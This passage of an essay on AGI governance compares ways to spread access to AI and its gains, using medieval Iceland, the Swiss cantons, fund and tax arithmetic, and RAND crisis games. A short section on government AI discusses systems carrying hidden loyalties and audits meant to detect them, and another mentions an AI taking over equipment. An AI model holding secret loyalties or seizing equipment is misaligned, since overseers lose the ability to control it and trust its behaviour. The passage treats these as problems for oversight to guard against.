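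Its objection to relying on defence is that attackers choose how to attack. They can release two diseases at once, or put a bomb in a shipping container instead of trying to get a missile past interceptors. A society that could stop one kind of attack would still have to stop all the others. This argument is strong if at least one cheap, unstoppable weapon could end civilisation, and much weaker if attacks cause serious but recoverable damage.

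The post also suggests that such a monopoly could keep most people comfortable. A commenter replied that people are safe only while they can threaten their rulers. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap offensive weapons protect the public. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Athenian rowers helped save their democracy, but China had gunpowder for about a thousand years without becoming a democracy. Weapons that help a crowd resist an army are also very different from weapons that let one person kill the population of a city.

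*Resilience via fragmented power* argues that concentrated power is the main source of existential risk, because a small group can neither dominate nor destroy a world in which power is fragmented. This holds only if each fragment is weak. If ten thousand groups could each release a deadly pandemic, each would have immense destructive power even though political power was fragmented. The disagreement is therefore largely about technology. If spreading AI mainly spreads the ability to resist, concentrated power is the greater danger, but if it spreads the ability to destroy everything, Bostrom's calculation is hard to reject.

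### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tries to avoid choosing between the two dangers. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without requiring them to hand more power to a central authority, a programme he calls defensive acceleration, or *d/acc* (2025). He expects decentralised and democratic societies to do best where defence is easy. Where offence has the advantage, he sees a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and stays in charge permanently.

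His example is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater tests detect new diseases early, air filters slow their spread, and pocket devices warn people when a virus is in the room. Suppose each infected person would still infect two others even with the filters. If people prevent 60 percent of those infections by wearing masks or staying at home, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones. The outbreak then dies away without anyone having to force people who refuse to cooperate.

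Buterin also argues that central authorities can themselves be dangerous. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. The origin of Covid remains disputed, but the general point doesn't depend on it, since a central authority can impose its mistakes on everyone.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that AGI might arrive within a few years, long before the defences are ready. He would start by making people legally liable for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If that were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing capacity by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Even the best-known advocate of decentralised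 defence therefore accepts that an emergency might require some central control.

Defensive technology also does not automatically favour ordinary people. Castles defended well, but only lords could afford them, and Buterin explicitly rejects that model. To protect ordinary people, defence has to be cheaper than attack and affordable to small groups. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* adds that missile defences can make rivals less secure, and that peace depends more on diplomacy than on inventions.

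*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a middle course: giving defenders better access to AI's cyber capabilities than attackers get. Some tiered releases already do this. But the same tool can find security weaknesses for a hospital or a blackmailer, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Small organisations may struggle to qualify, and whoever decides gains power over everyone else.

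### Medieval Iceland

Medieval Iceland had laws and courts for more than three centuries but no king, army or police to enforce them. Norse settlers founded a national assembly, the Althing, around 930. The country's only paid official was the lawspeaker, who recited the law from memory. A few dozen chieftains shared power, and every free farmer had to follow one of them but could in principle switch to another.

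Anyone who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself, with the help of relatives and his chieftain. The harshest sentence was full outlawry, after which anyone could kill the outlaw without penalty. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger. The arrangement survived a crisis around the year 1000, when Christians and pagans came close to fighting. Both sides asked the lawspeaker to decide, and accepted his ruling that everyone should be baptised. Much of what historians know about this early period comes from sagas that Icelanders wrote down two or three centuries later, so nobody can be sure how peaceful it was.

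Power became concentrated among fewer people, although weapons did not change. Chieftaincies were private property that owners could sell, share or leave to their heirs. From about 1097, a church tithe also brought income to the chieftains who owned churches. By about 1220, roughly half a dozen families held nearly all the chieftaincies. Where one family controlled a whole region, a farmer could no longer threaten to switch to another chieftain, so chieftains lost their main reason to treat followers well.

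These families then fought for control of the country. In 1238, well over two thousand men fought at Örlygsstaðir, where Gissur Thorvaldsson and his allies crushed the leaders of the Sturlung family. King Hákon of Norway had recruited several chieftains as his sworn followers and exploited their rivalries. In 1241, Gissur's men killed the writer and chieftain Snorri Sturluson, who had fallen out with the king. Between 1262 and 1264, Icelanders swore allegiance to the Norwegian crown and agreed to pay it taxes, hoping for peace. Iceland did not become a sovereign state again until 1918.

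The fighting was mild by modern standards. The economist David Friedman estimated in 1979 that the yearly death rate during the final fifty years of the conflict was about the same as the American murder rate of his own time. People may therefore submit to a protector long before violence threatens to destroy their society.

Iceland's system of private enforcement still lasted about 330 years, longer than classical Athenian democracy, so such systems need not collapse quickly. But Iceland had perhaps 50,000 people, an ocean protected it from invasion, and no individual had a weapon that could kill thousands. Its history is useful evidence of how dispersed power can become concentrated, though it provides almost none about how a society would fare if individuals held weapons of mass destruction.

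### The Swiss cantons

Power stayed dispersed for longer in Switzerland. The Swiss confederation traditionally dates from 1291, when the valley communities of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden promised to help one another against outsiders and to settle disputes by arbitration. By 1513, it had thirteen full members, called cantons, but no common government or standing army. Each canton kept its own militia and sent envoys to an assembly called the diet.

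Mountains made parts of the country hard to invade, and powerful neighbours gave the cantons a reason to stay together. Several cantons also jointly ruled conquered territories, which they might have lost if the alliance had broken up. In 1481, after a quarrel between rural and urban members nearly led to war, the cantons agreed at Stans not to attack one another.

The cantons still fought one another in the 1440s and again, mostly over religion, in 1531, 1656 and 1712. These wars did not destroy the confederation or leave one canton in charge of the rest. But people in the conquered territories had no vote in the diet, and a small circle of families governed cities such as Bern. The agreement of 1481 also committed the members to help one another put down rebellious subjects, and the relative peace among those who held power depended partly on this cooperation.

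Swiss power was also dispersed among thirteen governments that could police their own people and watch one another. A million independent owners of AI could not watch one another in the same way. The old confederation fell to a French invasion in 1798. After another short civil war in 1847, which killed about a hundred people, the Swiss adopted a constitution that created a federal government but left the cantons many of their powers.

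## Choosing measures that change access or stability

The Swiss constitution of 1848 made the country more stable while leaving much of its power dispersed. Societies with AGI may want to make similar changes, and the proposed measures range from a monthly payment to rules about whose orders a government's machines may follow. Three tests help to compare them:

- Which layer of access does the measure change: use, computing capacity, ownership or control?
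- Does it make the political order more likely to survive shocks without violence?
- Would it last once the public had lost its economic leverage?

Applying the last test means working out what a future ruler would have to do to end the measure and who could stop him. If he only has to sign an order, the measure depends on his goodwill. It is more likely to last if he needs the agreement of people who would lose from the change and who hold something he cannot do without.

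| Measure | Layer it changes | Effect on stability | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Use, since people can afford more of it | Reduce hardship and anger | A decision to stop paying |
| Public wealth fund | Ownership, through the state | Steadies incomes, but makes the state a bigger prize | A government that keeps the money |
| Individual shares in AI companies | Ownership | Give many people a stake in the rules | Cheap sales, weak shareholder rights or confiscation |
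| Personal computing power | Use, or capacity if people hold the machines | Makes people harder to cut off, but may help attackers | Seizure, or loss of electricity and updates |
| Competition rules | Ownership, capacity and control | Limit any one company's power, but may speed up a race | A regulator that obeys the companies or the ruler |
| Limits on whom government AI may obey | Control | Make coups harder | Anyone able to retrain the systems alone |
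| Outside audits | None directly, but they show who has control | Make secret loyalties harder to hide | Loss of access, money or independence |

A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. Cash transfers, for example, help stability but are easy to cancel.

### What it would cost to pay everyone

Suppose a government divides 30 percent of national income equally among everyone. If national income is 80,000 dollars per person, each person would receive 24,000 dollars a year.

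The government could pay for this from a fund that owns shares and other assets. If the fund earns 5 percent a year and pays out every return, its size has to be

0.30 / 0.05 = 6 times national income.

Such a fund would stay the same size while the economy grew. With growth of 3 percent a year, the payments would buy as much as before but would fall to 15 percent of national income after about 23 years. To keep pace, the fund would have to reinvest 3 of the 5 percentage points it earned, and its size would have to be

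0.30 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 15 times national income.

AGI might raise both returns and growth, so the gap between them matters more than either number.

| Yearly return | Yearly growth | Fund needed to keep pace, as a multiple of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 6 |
| 5% | 3% | 15 |
| 10% | 3% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 15% | 6 |
| 20% | 18% | 15 |

These are very large funds. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, is worth a little under four times the country's yearly output. If a fund returned 5 percent a year and the economy grew 3 percent, a government that started with nothing and put in 5 percent of national income each year would need about 60 years to reach six times national income and about a century to reach fifteen times. A country that expects AGI sooner would have to acquire assets some other way, for example by requiring AI companies to hand over shares.

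A tax could start much faster. If capital receives 87 percent of national income, the rate on capital income has to be

0.30 / 0.87 = about 34 percent.

With a capital share of 40 percent, the rate would be 75 percent. Automation therefore makes the payment easier to fund, but it also makes people less able to insist on it. The 34 percent rate also assumes that owners don't hide income or move it abroad, and that the government has no other spending. If a fifth of capital income escaped the tax, the rate would have to rise to 43 percent. If no income escaped but other public spending took a further 20 percent of national income, the rate would be 57 percent.

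The fund and the tax lead to very different amounts of state ownership, even though they can look equivalent. With a capital share of 87 percent and a return of 5 percent, all the capital in the country is worth 17.4 times national income. The smaller fund would own about 34 percent of it, the same fraction that the tax takes from capital income. The larger fund would have to do the reinvesting that private owners do under the tax, so it would own 86 percent, which would give whoever controlled the government control of nearly the whole economy.

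Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue once people earn little from work. Such taxes might later stop working, because most of what AGI systems produce could go into building more machines instead of things people buy. If consumer spending fell to a third of national income, a tax that raised 30 percent of national income would have to take 90 percent of what people spent. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AGI systems. They compare this to harvesting a forest or a fishery, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 percent. A 4 percent tax would take four-fifths of a 5 percent return but only a fifth of a 20 percent return.

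*Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a charge on the use of AI models, which the seller would collect at the point of sale. A country with few data centres, such as India, could then tax the AI its people use even if the models run abroad. But when a company runs its own models in its own factories, there is no sale of AI to tax. The tax could therefore fall on small businesses that subscribe to AI services and miss the largest owners, unless the government also measured the owners' internal use.

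### Who would control the capital

Once the government has the revenue, it has to decide whether to hand out money or the assets that earn it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for Epoch AI, rank proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens:

1. Under philanthropic giving, owners donate because they expect other owners to do the same. Citizens control nothing, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.
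2. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
3. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares on citizens' behalf. It can vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad.
4. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves and receive the dividends directly.
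5. In the most extreme version, citizens also own particular machines or buildings, with a "kill switch" that lets them redirect, stop or even destroy their equipment.

Universal basic services, such as free food and housing, also differ in that they limit how people can use the support. The ranking has exceptions. For example, a democratically run fund that voted all its shares together might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who rarely voted.

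Trammell and Ho say the usual case for going beyond cash is that a basic income relies on the state to keep supporting people whose work it no longer needs. They think this worry may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to old and disabled people, and rich taxpayers fund the courts that punish any one of them who cheats. Suppose an owner could save 10 million dollars by evading tax but would then lose 1 million a year in penalties. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those losses are worth 20 million, so he pays the tax. Such penalties would not stop all the owners from agreeing to stop paying, because nobody would be left to enforce them.

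Alaska shows how easily a government can reduce a payment even when the recipients can vote. The state's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. The constitution protected the fund's capital but not the dividend. Alaskans could respond at the next election, and the winner had promised larger dividends. People without effective votes would not have that option.

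Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital instead of cash that people could use to buy it. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Wide ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few owners, a benefit that individuals ignore when they decide what to buy. And managing investments may be much cheaper on a large scale, especially if only large investors can buy into private companies.

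Russia's privatisation shows what can go wrong with individual shares. From 1992, the government gave each citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and managers and financiers gained control of much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would have stopped the cheap sales, but it would not have helped small shareholders who had no real influence because managers ignored them.

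Kill switches would give citizens who own machines back something like the power to strike. If a tenth of them stopped their machines for a month, they would lose that month's income from the machines, and the government would lose the tax on it. Trammell and Ho present the idea as an extreme case and warn of immense risks if a country did it badly. A hacker or foreign enemy who gained control of the switches could shut down an economy. The switches would restore lost leverage better than most measures, but they could make a country much less stable.

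The government could also give people computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving everyone a share of a powerful model's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. Epoch AI's estimates put the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at very roughly 12 to 17 million H100 chips or their equivalent. Dividing half of that equally among everyone alive would have given each person 1 to 1.5 minutes a day on one chip. If total capacity doubled every nine months, each person's share would reach a whole chip in seven or eight years. But if the chips are in a company's data centre, people have only a right to use them, which the company can stop honouring.

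### Rules for companies and machines

Competition rules can spread access without public payments. In the earlier example of five organisations with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent, splitting the largest into two equal parts would lower the concentration index from 2,650 to 1,850. That is equivalent to going from 3.8 equal-sized holders to 5.4. But if both halves still rented their chips from one cloud company, that company could cut them both off. Useful rules would therefore also cover supply contracts, cross-ownership and customers' ability to move their data to a rival.

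Competition also has drawbacks. Companies under pressure may skip safety tests, and a larger number of developers may be harder to monitor. If a capability could kill millions of people, a government might want to limit who has it, even though restricting its release concentrates control. Competition does not spread income if the same few families own all the competing companies.

Limits on whom government AI may obey have a direct effect on who can control it. A police system might refuse unlawful orders, for example, and accept changes to its instructions only with the approval of several independent officials. Suppose six of nine officials must approve any change, and each has a 20 percent chance of approving an unlawful one. If they decide independently, an unlawful change has a 0.3 percent chance of going through, compared with 20 percent if one official decided alone. The same rule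 would still let through 91 percent of lawful changes if each official had an 80 percent chance of approving them. But if one person appoints all nine officials, the rule may offer little more protection than requiring a single official's approval.

Building AI systems to refuse unlawful orders could remain effective after people lose their economic leverage, more so than most measures, because it does not depend on the public being able to strike. But someone has to know what a system would actually do, so outside auditors test it for secret loyalties and check who can change it. If one audit has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, three independent audits have a 66 percent chance, but three that use the same flawed test may have no better chance than one.

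Auditors also need to be able to report bad news without losing their income. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about 25 million dollars for auditing and 27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. An auditor of government AI would need its own income, a right to publish, and a court or legislature able to act on its findings, because publishing them would not by itself restore control that people had lost.

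### The DeepMind Institute's eleven policies

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven economic policies for a society in which AI becomes much more capable and widespread. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, which such policies would affect. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its essays represent their authors' views, not Google's official position.

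Jacobs and Imas assess policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. The policies differ considerably in feasibility. Jacobs and Imas are optimistic overall because they believe society has the capacity and tools to shape the economic transition.

These criteria overlap with the three tests but do not replace them. A payment could improve welfare without changing who controls AI. A policy could suit every economic scenario, from mild job losses to full automation, and still be repealed because nobody could stop a ruler from doing so. Feasibility also matters, but a policy that is easy to adopt may be as easy to cancel.

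A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 interventions in work, welfare and taxation. It makes a more specific recommendation, a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. As an invented example, suppose that retraining scores 8 out of 10 if AI causes mild disruption and 1 if it replaces all work, that a basic income scores 3 and 9, and that a negative income tax scores 6 and 7. The largest possible regret is 8 for retraining, 5 for the basic income and 2 for the negative income tax, so a government that cannot tell which future is coming would choose the negative income tax.

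Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. For example, the government might guarantee $24,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns. Someone who earned $20,000 would receive $14,000, and someone who earned $48,000 would receive nothing. The scheme costs relatively little while most people have jobs and expands automatically as people lose them. But once nobody earned wages, most people would live on a government payment they had no economic power to defend.

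The paper's scores come from an automated method that uses multiple software agents. It can apply the same questions consistently to many policies, but the scores are still judgements about a future nobody has observed. If the agents rely on similar models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

### RAND's crisis games

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) instead examines what people would do in a crisis. Its researchers ran 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026, in which they presented a plausible crisis and asked players to work out its consequences and decide how to respond. Some games concerned an economic crisis, and others the response of business and civil society. A typical game lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government, others led companies or civic groups,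 and the rest studied AI policy or worked at think tanks.

Four concerns kept returning:

- In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond.
- They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as the need for public spending rose.
- They feared that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process.
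- They found no good answer to competition with China, because faster adoption could destabilise the United States while slower adoption could cost it economic and geopolitical ground.

RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it starts when job losses pass a set threshold. This would help if a legislature were too slow or divided to act during a crisis. RAND also wants governments to be able to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on developers' reports, and to plan measures for dealing with dominant companies, from information sharing to emergency intervention. It suggests using the time before a crisis to try out shorter working weeks, basic income, national service and more care work. It also proposes coordinating AI taxes internationally so that companies cannot escape them by moving.

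The games are weak evidence about what will happen. The organisers chose the crisis, so players' alarm about it is little evidence of how likely it is. If players given an unemployment crisis would complain about slow retraining equally often whether or not such a crisis was coming, hearing that complaint in nearly every game should not change an observer's estimate of its likelihood. The 26 games are also not independent observations, because the same organisation designed them all and drew its players from similar professions. Players did not face the real loss of a job, an election or a company. RAND's staff used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the result, a process that may have favoured common themes over unusual ones.

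Games are better at revealing gaps in preparation than at showing how likely the simulated events are. If experienced officials repeatedly conclude during games that they have no legal power to start emergency payments, a government can check whether that is true and, if so, fix it.

### Who writes the social contract, and when

Experts and AI companies have begun drafting plans for sharing the gains from AI. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* introduces a series of essays by economists, policy researchers and political thinkers, including Korinek and Jacobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance and support for particular industries if job losses are moderate. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, Anthropic mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity, but says it is less certain about the right answers in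 that case.

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), Andy Hall thinks offers from the companies cannot work. Social contracts, he writes, "tend to get extracted from the powerful by the affected". Experts and companies are drafting terms for a public that has not yet decided what it wants. Hall also expects the politics to differ from those of a recession, because voters would see a booming economy that had shut them out. Their anger might prevent the boom.

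The history of democracy gives this view considerable support, since British reformers in 1831 acted to avoid a revolution. Otto von Bismarck is a partial counterexample. He introduced health insurance in Germany in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889. Workers did not write those laws, but his government feared what people might demand, and Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from a growing socialist movement. The pensions outlasted both him and the German Empire, so how a measure begins does not determine how long it lasts.

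If Hall is right, timing becomes difficult. People may not organise until AI has harmed them, but by then they may have little left to bargain with. Let a be the share of people who have lost their work to AI and therefore have a reason to organise, and let 1 − a be the share whose work is still needed. If bargaining power is proportional to

a(1 − a),

it is greatest when half of all work is gone. It is only about a third as strong when a is 10 percent, because few people are angry, or 90 percent, because few are needed. If automation takes 5 percent of jobs each year, a stays between 20 and 80 percent for 12 years. If it takes 25 percent a year, that period lasts less than two and a half years, which is shorter than an American presidential term. The formula is only an illustration, and people could organise earlier if they saw what was coming. But it shows why the speed of automation matters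 even if the destination is the same.

It also gives a reason to slow the replacement of workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine urge developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, which would give more people time to acquire assets and skills in the AI economy. They also propose publicly funded defences against pandemics and cyberattacks to weaken the case for centralising AI.

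In 2025, Drago and Laine calculated that, on existing trends, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long programming tasks with 80 percent reliability. The length of task that AI could complete was then doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which would shorten the seven years to roughly four. The time for bargaining may therefore be shorter than Drago and Laine expected, although programming is only one part of the economy.

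People who bargain during this period should be wary of promises of cash, which have the commitment problem, because those who make them may later have no reason to pay. Shares with real votes, keys to government AI or hardware that people hold themselves would be harder to take back. Detailed plans drafted in advance would still be useful, because a movement with two years of leverage could otherwise spend all that time arguing about what to ask for. This is compatible with Hall's objection as long as the affected people can reject the experts' drafts and choose their own terms.

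### The post-growth alternative

Most of these proposals take rapid growth as given and focus on how to share the gains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) questions the aim of growth itself. It argues that companies competing for profit and speed will build AI that serves those goals, so making AI safe also requires changing the economy in which people develop it. Post-growth economists want rich countries to pursue wellbeing, equality and environmental sustainability instead of higher output. They argue that production remains closely tied to energy and materials, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

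O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimisation with satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of as much as possible. They would also cap resource use, because efficiency alone may not reduce it. If AI halved the energy needed to make each product but production tripled, total energy use would rise by 50 percent. They prefer AI tools that increase people's autonomy to AI agents that act alone, and they want societies to govern AI as a commons, a resource that its users manage together. If AGI caused mass unemployment, they would add policies such as a wealth tax and a basic income.

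Judged by the three tests, governing AI as a commons is the most ambitious of these ideas because it could spread both ownership and control. Resource caps could slow automation and help people keep their leverage for longer. But whoever enforced a cap on computing would decide who could run AI, so the cap might concentrate control unless many independent groups shared that decision.

Critics of post-growth doubt that it would work or that people would accept it. The economist Branko Milanović has argued that holding world output constant would either keep billions of people poor or require drastic cuts to incomes in rich countries. Post-growth economists can reply that they want only rich countries to stop pursuing growth. In 2024, Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth, one branch of post-growth thinking, and concluded that almost 90 percent offered opinions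 instead of analysis. Their conclusion is a criticism of the evidence so far and doesn't prove that the policies would fail.

Growth also makes redistribution easier, because a fixed payment takes up a shrinking share of national income. In an economy that does not grow, every increase in one group's income has to come from somebody else's, which could make politics more bitter. But a fund in such an economy would not have to reinvest to keep pace with national income, so a fund worth six times national income would be enough if it still earned 5 percent.

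Competition between countries is a harder problem. A country that limited its AI while its rivals did not might eventually be unable to defend its way of life, however content its people were. Post-growth limits on AI would therefore need either international agreement or an advantage for defence over attack large enough that a country with less AI could still protect itself.
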